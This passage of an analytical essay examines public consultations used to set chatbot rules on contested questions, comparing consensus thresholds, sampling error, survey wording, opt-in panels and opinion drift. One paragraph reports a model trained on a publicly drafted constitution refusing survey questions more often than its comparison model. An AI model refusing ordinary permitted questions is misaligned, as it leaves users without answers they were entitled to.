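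The adopted change clarified that the chatbot may write persuasive political content for a broad audience on any political topic, including content about a specific politician, party or campaign. The earlier rule already allowed persuasive political content if it didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. The change lets a user ask for a one-sided text, but it doesn't determine which side the chatbot should take when a user asks what is right. It is therefore closer to allowing a steerable response than to treating a question as settled.

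Many participants also wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, which is the harm to other people (e) in the cost model from the section on stakes. Someone who ranks four answers to a single prompt has little reason to think about what happens when thousands of campaigns send the same request. OpenAI notes that its study didn't necessarily capture such effects, which is a fair reason not to treat the rankings as decisive, and also a reason to ask participants about those effects directly next time.

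A large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own earlier intentions but that it needed to do more research and product work on safeguards first, so the restriction stayed in place. This resembles the problem discussed earlier, in which a restriction survives because lifting it counts as the change. Because OpenAI's reason was practical, more support wouldn't necessarily have changed the outcome. But without a deadline or a published test for the safeguards, the public can't tell how long a deferral will last.

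OpenAI kept the final decision on both proposals, and LLMBase makes the same point about the process as a whole. The consultation still had some value because it changed the wording of a rule, but the participants' advice did not bind OpenAI.

### Average ratings instead of vote shares

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI researchers released in January 2026, presents a dataset from the same study, with criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants didn't see.

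The full dataset has around 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four per prompt. Language models and human reviewers merged criteria that made the same point, then selected compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. About 95% of prompts have four. As with Anthropic's 95 ideas, the number of criteria included depended on the size of the list, and no criterion needed a particular level of support.

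An average rating reflects how strongly people feel, which a vote share leaves out. Suppose 60% of participants rate one criterion 10 and the other 40% rate it −5, so its average is 4. If 90% rate another criterion 3 and 10% rate it −10, its average is 1.7. The criterion with the 60/40 split therefore ranks above the one with the 90/10 split. Averaging could be a good way to protect a small group with a lot at stake, but it also rewards people who exaggerate.

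Hitzig and colleagues give widely rated criteria only a modest advantage when scoring answers against the full dataset. They multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10.

The researchers then tested the criteria on new answers to 140 prompts. They recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, so a chatbot that always gave the higher-scoring answer would still often give users the one they liked less. The scores predicted the group's overall ranking better, matching about three quarters of its pairwise comparisons.

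OpenAI didn't commit to training its models on these criteria. Hitzig and colleagues say that a higher score isn't always better and that the shorter list often reflects the dominant views among participants. They present the dataset as a way to study disagreement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. That description doesn't specify how much weight later rounds will have.

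*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with the same limitation, collected preferences from representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries. The dataset can help developers train models for people who want different things, but participants didn't vote on which rules a chatbot should follow.

### What participants wanted on contested questions

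Several consultations covered balance, and participants usually favored it. In the study by Huang and colleagues, some of the accepted statements were that the model should present all sides of a situation and reflect both sides of the political spectrum. The resulting constitution included instructions to be as unbiased and objective as possible "regardless of topic" and to acknowledge more than one correct answer. One of the researchers' opening statements had recommended balance on controversial political issues, which may have given early participants the idea, though the researchers doubt that their opening statements affected the result much.

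In the Remesh studies, 84% supported a clause telling the assistant to give varying viewpoints on wars and conflicts and not take sides, while 64% supported a clause about presenting a range of evidence on vaccines. The votes don't explain the difference. People may want balance more on war than on vaccines, but the vaccine clause also applied only when there was no medical consensus and required peer-reviewed journals. The votes suggest that a developer should measure opinion on the assistant's behavior separately for each topic.

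These results don't show that the public wants balance at every opinion split. Someone can agree that an AI should present all sides and still be annoyed when it does so for a claim they consider absurd. A better test would give people the same request with different opinion splits or strengths of evidence and ask when they would accept a one-sided answer.

One prompt in the *CoVal* dataset asks whether universal basic income would help the American economy. On average, raters favored presenting arguments for and against, and opposed taking a clear, one-sided stance. Another criterion with a positive average rating said the answer should stay neutral unless there was overwhelming evidence either way, which is nearly the epistemic criterion from the debate about teaching. The shorter list of criteria kept the instruction to give both sides but dropped the exception for overwhelming evidence.

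Participants didn't want neutrality on everything. Another prompt came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Under the shorter list, the chatbot should challenge sexist stereotypes and warn about the legal risks. The full list also called for both a clear moral objection and a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The shorter list included neither, so a chatbot that followed it would reject the stereotype but have no instruction on whether to condemn the manager.

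Support for balance also doesn't guarantee balanced answers. Huang and colleagues tested their models on questions from American opinion surveys. The model trained on the public constitution matched the opinions of every political group slightly less well than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because it declined to answer more often, probably as a result of its principles on impartiality. The participants had asked for answers that present all sides of a political question, which a refusal doesn't do.

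The same model was more willing to take a side on some other questions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it said no and explained the evidence, while the comparison model said it had no view. It also said that dogfighting should be banned, which the comparison model refused to discuss. On climate change, it reported the scientific consensus but wouldn't give its own judgment. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the answers don't measure how often the models differ. Still, they show that a public vote for objectivity can lead a model to take sides on well-established facts and some moral questions while staying out of politics.

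### The consultations compared

The standards differed so much that the same level of support could pass one and fail the other. A statement with 84% agreement in each group would have missed the cut-off for Anthropic's public constitution, while a clause with 63% stayed in the Remesh medical policy. If we treat men and women as the two groups, the three Remesh policies have group-aware consensus scores between 0.56 and 0.65, all below the constitution's cut-off of 0.723. The comparison is rough, because Polis forms its groups from votes and a long policy gives people more to object to than a short statement does. Still, Huang and colleagues could have rejected policies that Konya and colleagues could reasonably describe as having strong public support.

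| | Huang and colleagues | Konya and colleagues | OpenAI | Hitzig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 Americans | 1,500 to 1,600 Americans per policy | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | The participants in OpenAI's 2025 study, plus new people for the test |
| What they judged | 275 short statements | Open answers, then clauses and whole policies | Four answers to each prompt | Criteria for good answers |
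| Number used | Group-aware consensus of at least 0.723, or about 85% in each of two groups | Ranking by minimum group agreement, with no cut-off | About 80% agreement with the Model Spec Ranker, with no cut-off for changes | Highest average ratings, up to four per prompt |
| Who made the choice | Researchers, who matched the 95 ideas in Anthropic's constitution | Facilitators, who chose 7 to 15 clauses | OpenAI's internal review | Researchers, with help from language models |
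| What happened to the rest | Left out of the constitution, with nothing in its place | Left out of the first draft; no clause had to pass the final vote | Rejected or deferred, even with wide support | Kept in the full dataset |

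## Whether a measured split is exact and stable enough for a threshold

Every vote share in these consultations came from one sample of people answering particular questions at a particular time. If a different sample or wording could have moved the result across the threshold, the chatbot's answer depends on how the developer ran the survey as well as on what the public thinks.

### Sampling error

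Suppose exactly 60% of a large city's residents support closing the center to cars. If a pollster asks 1,000 residents chosen at random, the measured share will usually be a little above or below 60%. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of people asked. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, which here means within 3 percentage points.

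A developer with a 60% threshold who takes a measured 61% at face value will often be wrong. A more careful developer could use a one-sided 95% test, which requires a measured share 1.645 standard errors above 60%. A statement with true support of 60% would then pass only 5% of the time.

| Votes | Margin of error at 60% | Measured share needed to conclude that support exceeds 60% |
|---|---|---|
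| 1,000 | ±3 points | 62.5% |
| 139 | ±8 points | 67% |
| 70 | ±11.5 points | 70% |

If all 38,252 votes in Anthropic's consultation were cast on the 275 statements that passed moderation, the average statement received about 139 votes. Two equal-sized opinion groups would each have cast about 70 of them.

The careful test also rejects many statements whose true support is above the threshold. If true support is 65%, a statement passes about 95% of the time with 1,000 votes but only about a third of the time with 139. A company that wanted to keep a question open could do so by asking fewer people, so a published threshold needs to include a minimum number of votes.

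Sampling error was large compared with the score differences that decided which statements entered Anthropic's public constitution. A statement with 85% agreement among 70 people in each of two groups scores about 0.72, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.10. The median statement scored 0.70, well within that margin of the 0.723 cut-off. Picking the highest scores also favors statements whose sampled voters happened to agree more than the wider public would, so a second vote would probably give the accepted statements slightly lower scores on average.

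These margins assume a simple random sample. But pollsters weight their results, counting some respondents more than others to make the sample match the population, and this usually makes the estimate less precise. Gallup (2026) gives a margin of ±4 points for a telephone poll of 1,001 American adults, about what a simple random sample of 600 would have.

### Why the lowest group rate reads low

Suppose a survey covers six separate groups of 100 people, and true support for a statement is 75% in every group. The standard error in each group is 4.3 points, so some groups will come out above 75% and others below. Minimum group agreement takes the lowest of the six, which on average is about 69.5%. With 20 such groups, the average minimum would be about 67%.

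A rule that requires more than 70% in every group would reject this statement about 62% of the time, or about 48% of the time if exactly 70% is enough. A 70% rule for all 600 people together would accept it more than 99% of the time.

In the Remesh consultation on medical advice, overall support was 75%, and the lowest group rate was 70%. In a group of 100, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. But women were one of the groups at 70%, and if about 500 participants were women, chance is a much less likely explanation. A developer should therefore publish the size of each group along with its agreement rate.

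Applying the careful test to every group makes false rejections more common. A group of 100 would need at least 78% support to show that its true support exceeds 70%, and six groups whose true support is 75% would almost never all reach 78%. The developer could instead reject a statement only when some group is clearly below 70%. This would cause fewer false rejections but could miss real objections from small groups. A group of 100 could block a statement with 62% support or less, but a group of 20 with 55% support couldn't, because the shortfall could be due to chance in a sample that small.

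Wu and Bodhwani point out that dividing the public into more groups leaves fewer people in each. They mention partial pooling as one remedy, which moves a small group's estimate toward the figure for the whole population. If support is 68% in a group and 75% in the whole population, pooling with equal weights gives 71.5%. But the same weights would raise an estimate of 15% support among car owners to 45%, hiding much of their opposition. The amount of pooling therefore has to depend on how much the groups really differ.

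### Missing votes

In Anthropic's consultation, 1,002 people cast at most 14% of the roughly 275,000 votes they could have cast on the 275 statements. Polis calculates each group's agreement rate from actual votes, but it sorts people into groups partly by the averages it fills in for missing votes.

Suppose 75% of voters agree with a statement that the city center should be closed to cars, and 25% disagree. The average vote is halfway between a pass and an agree, so Polis treats everyone who hasn't seen the statement as a mild supporter, including car owners who would reject it. If it places those car owners in a group with supporters of the closure, the group's agreement rate can hide their objection.

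This grouping step becomes unreliable when there are few votes. Blair and colleagues suspect that this is why the Polis ranking got worse in their tests as more votes were missing. They prove that estimates from their own measures, which don't fill in missing votes, approach the true scores as the number of participants grows.

However, their proof requires an enormous number of participants. One example is a conversation with 275 statements, where each participant has at least a 14% chance of voting on any statement and at least 14% of the public is on each side of it. Their formula requires about 2.8 billion participants to estimate one pairwise disagreement score to within 0.1 of its true value with 95% confidence. That is a worst case, but their measures gave stable rankings in tests with fewer than 3,000 voters. A developer would have to rely on such tests, since no real consultation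 could meet the conditions of the proof.

The missing votes also aren't random, because Polis shows some statements more often than others. Under the formula Blair and colleagues took from its software, a statement with 80% agreement is four times as likely to appear next as an otherwise similar one with 40%. Unpopular statements therefore tend to get fewer votes and have larger margins of error.

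### Wording and the habit of agreeing

Changing a few words can reverse a majority. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample which should be the higher priority for President Bush, domestic policy or foreign policy. In that half, 52% chose domestic policy and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism," and 52% chose the war on terrorism while 33% chose domestic policy.

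Other changes in wording have little effect. In 2006, Gallup asked half of a sample about marriages between "same-sex couples" and the other half about marriages between "homosexuals." Support for legal recognition was 42% with the first wording and 39% with the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

The questions that come earlier in a survey may matter more. In Gallup's 2004 polls, support for recognizing same-sex marriages was 33% in March, without earlier questions about gay rights, 42% in May, with them, and 32% in July, without them. But Gallup didn't assign the order at random, and in 2005 support was 39% in a poll without the earlier questions and 37% in a later poll with them. The evidence for an effect is therefore suggestive but not strong.

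The tendency to agree with any statement raises measured support. In a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*). If 7% of respondents agree with everything and 60% of the others support closing the city center, measured support is 7% + 0.93 × 60%, or about 63%.

A developer can check for this by giving half the respondents the opposite statement, that the city should keep its center open to cars. The same 7% would agree with that too, so measured support for it would be about 44%. The two shares add up to 107%, and the extra 7 points are the people who would agree with either statement. This works only if everyone who answers sincerely agrees with exactly one of the two statements, so the developer has to write a true opposite and handle passes separately.

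### Online opt-in panels

Many online surveys use opt-in samples, which recruit people through advertisements or reward websites instead of selecting them at random. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three such samples against 28 benchmarks from sources such as government surveys and official vote counts. The opt-in estimates were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 points for panels recruited at random. The opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults who received food stamps by an average of 16 points.

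A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of error. With 10,000 respondents, the margin of sampling error at 60% is ±1 point, but the result can still be off by six points if the sample is unrepresentative. However, the benchmarks were mostly facts about people's lives, and both kinds of sample did well on 2020 presidential vote shares. Opinions about chatbots have no official benchmark, so nobody knows how large the error is for them.

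Some respondents in opt-in surveys don't answer honestly. Pew asked the respondents in Mercer's study about four things that almost certainly none of them had done, and 18% said they had done at least one, including 10% who said they had visited the International Space Station. Removing everyone who failed these trap questions cut the share who answered yes to 10 or more questions from 7% to 1%. Keeping only people whom Pew could match to voter records instead raised that share to 12%, because many honest respondents had declined to give their names.

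False answers are a particular problem for rules that require agreement in every group. Among respondents who said they were Hispanic, 13% answered yes to 10 or more questions. Mercer warns against concluding that Hispanic people answer surveys badly, since insincere respondents tend to say they are Hispanic, often falsely. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* similarly raises the possibility that people who misstate their schooling also answer other questions carelessly.

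Suppose 13% of the people counted in a group don't belong to it and agree with everything, and 62% of the rest support a statement. Measured support is then 67%, so the statement passes a two-thirds rule that it should have failed, and the group loses its veto. Random recruitment reduces the problem but doesn't make group figures exact. On Pew's randomly recruited panels, the average error was between 3.6 and 3.8 points for young adults, Hispanic adults, Black adults and people with no more than a high school education.

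Huang and colleagues couldn't balance Anthropic's sample by race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. Their screening reduced nonsense, but it can't show how many participants answered sincerely.

### Opinion after deliberation

Even honest respondents may be answering a question they have never thought about. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what people think once they have considered an issue. Organizers survey a random sample, then give participants balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and take the survey again.

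*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on more than 500 registered US voters who spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing five national issues. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live and work in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Both drops were much larger than the sampling error in a typical national poll, and both turned a majority within the party into a minority.

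A good reason to give the result after deliberation more weight is that participants had heard the objections to their first answers. But the public that uses the chatbot hasn't spent a weekend with experts. If 79% of a group holds a view and the chatbot takes the opposite side because a few hundred people changed their minds, most of that group will reasonably ask who decided this for them. The organizers also influence the result somewhat by choosing the briefing materials and the experts.

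A cautious developer could require a majority to meet the threshold both before and after deliberation. A question would stay open if people abandoned the majority view after hearing objections, or if only the participants had come to accept it. Polling people before and after deliberation also works for opinion about the chatbot's conduct. In 2023, Meta used this method to ask about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave.

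### Same-sex marriage, 1996 to 2026

Opinion also changes without organized deliberation. When Gallup first asked Americans about legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996, 27% were in favor. Support reached 71% in 2022 and 2023.

For several years after 2021, the overall figure for support of same-sex marriage did not reflect a large drop among Republicans. Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025) reports that overall support stayed between 68% and 71% while Republican support fell from 55% to 41%. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that a year later support was 37% among Republicans, 67% among independents, 87% among Democrats and 65% overall.

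The table applies two rules to the question of whether same-sex marriage should be legal. One requires two thirds of all adults, and the other requires a majority among Republicans, independents and Democrats separately.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Two thirds of all adults | Majority in every party group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 70% | 55% | Settled | Settled |
| 2022 | 71% | 55% | Settled | Settled |
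| 2023 | 71% | No majority | Settled | Open |
| 2024 | 69% | No majority | Settled | Open |
| 2025 | 68% | 41% | Settled | Open |
| 2026 | 65% | 37% | Open | Open |

From 2023 to 2025, a chatbot using the fixed rule would have said that same-sex marriage should be legal, while one using the cross-group rule would have presented both sides. Under the fixed rule, growing disagreement between the parties doesn't affect the answer as long as total support stays above the threshold. The cross-group rule takes that disagreement into account, but it also lets a shift within one party change the answer for everyone.

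The 2026 entry for the fixed rule is uncertain. With a margin of ±4 points, true support could be from 61% to 69%, a range that includes two thirds. The result also depends on how the developer counts the 3% with no opinion. If the developer leaves them out, support is 65/97, or just over 67%, and the question is still settled.

The fall in support among Republicans is probably too large to be sampling error, but the group's membership may have changed. If some Republicans who supported same-sex marriage now call themselves independents, Republican support would fall even if nobody changed their mind. A group that people can choose to join or leave is therefore a less reliable basis for a veto than one defined by age.

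### When a settled question should reopen

A chatbot that rechecked a single threshold after every poll would keep changing its answer. Gallup's rounded annual figures for support for same-sex marriage were 64% in 2017, 67% in 2018, 63% in 2019 and 67% in 2020. Under the two-thirds rule, the question would have been settled in 2018, reopened in 2019, settled again in 2020 and reopened in 2026.

Separate thresholds for settling and reopening, like those Community Notes uses, prevent most reversals due to chance. If a question becomes settled at 70% and reopens only below 60%, same-sex marriage became settled in 2021 and still is. The gap should be wider than the usual difference between two polls. If each poll has a margin of ±4 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 5.7 points, so a six-point gap would be enough to prevent most chance reversals. The developer could also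 wait for two consecutive polls below the lower threshold, but would then react to a real change a year late.

If the chatbot has one threshold for taking a side and a lower one for dropping it, its behavior depends on past support as well as current support. Two countries could both have 65% support today, and the chatbot would take a side only in the one where support had once reached 70%. People in the minority there could fairly complain that they have to win back more support than an equally large minority elsewhere. The developer can reply that users need some stability, but that is a weak reason to give one side's past support so much weight on a moral question.

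With an expiry date, the chatbot would go back to presenting alternatives after a set period unless a new survey confirmed the old result. How long that period should be depends on how far support is above the threshold and how quickly opinion is changing. Between 2022 and 2026, Republican support for same-sex marriage fell by an average of 4.5 points a year. At that rate, the 55% measured in 2022 would drop to 50% in just over a year. Overall support fell by 1.5 points a year, so it would take almost three years to fall from 71% to two thirds. A developer in 2022 couldn't have known either rate, which is a reason to keep the period short when the margin is small.

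Expiry also gives power to whoever pays for the surveys. A company that disliked a settled answer could let it lapse by not repeating the survey. Publishing a fixed schedule would prevent this, especially if an outside organization ran the surveys. Some answers shouldn't expire at all. If a developer treats a question about vaccines as settled because of the evidence, only new evidence should reopen it.

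Political activity could also reopen a question, as it would under the test that Hess and McAvoy use in teaching. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026), in *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*, report that lawmakers in at least 11 states had recently introduced measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage. Idaho's House passed a resolution asking the Supreme Court to undo its 2015 decision. But most of the measures made little progress, the court turned away an appeal to overturn the decision, and lawmakers in a similar number of states proposed protections. A few legislators can introduce a bill, so a rule that counted bills would let them reopen almost any question. Requiring a bill to pass would make the test stricter, but it would still give legislators more say than the public that the developer surveyed.

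### Whether the chatbot's answers change the next poll

A chatbot that takes a side may persuade some of the people whose opinions the developer later measures. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to talk with an AI model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The model that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

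This is good evidence that an AI can change political attitudes, but the shifts don't convert directly into vote shares, because someone who moves from 20 to 24 on the scale still opposes the candidate. The researchers had also told the models to persuade, so a chatbot that only recommends closing the city center would probably have a smaller effect.

Even a small effect on opinion can add up over several years. Suppose support for closure is 62%, the threshold is 60%, and the chatbot recommends closure. Each year, half of the opponents ask it about the subject, and 5% of those who ask change their minds. Opposition shrinks by 2.5% a year, from 38% to about 29.5% after ten years. Support has then risen above 70% although nobody has produced a new argument. The developer might take the increase as proof that the original decision was right.

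These numbers are invented, and some users might react against the chatbot's advice instead. But if the effect is real, it makes a lower threshold for reopening harder to defend, because the chatbot's own answers would help keep support above it. The votes would also be weaker evidence, because residents who take their view from the same chatbot are like the followers of a single commentator in the earlier example, and their votes together provide little more evidence than one vote.

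The developer could rely only on polls from before the chatbot began to take a side, but those become outdated. A better check is to keep giving a random tenth of users a balanced answer and later compare their opinions with everyone else's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, the developer would need to survey about 37,000 people in each group. The comparison would also tend to understate the chatbot's effect on opinion, because users who hear the recommendation can pass it on to those who don't.
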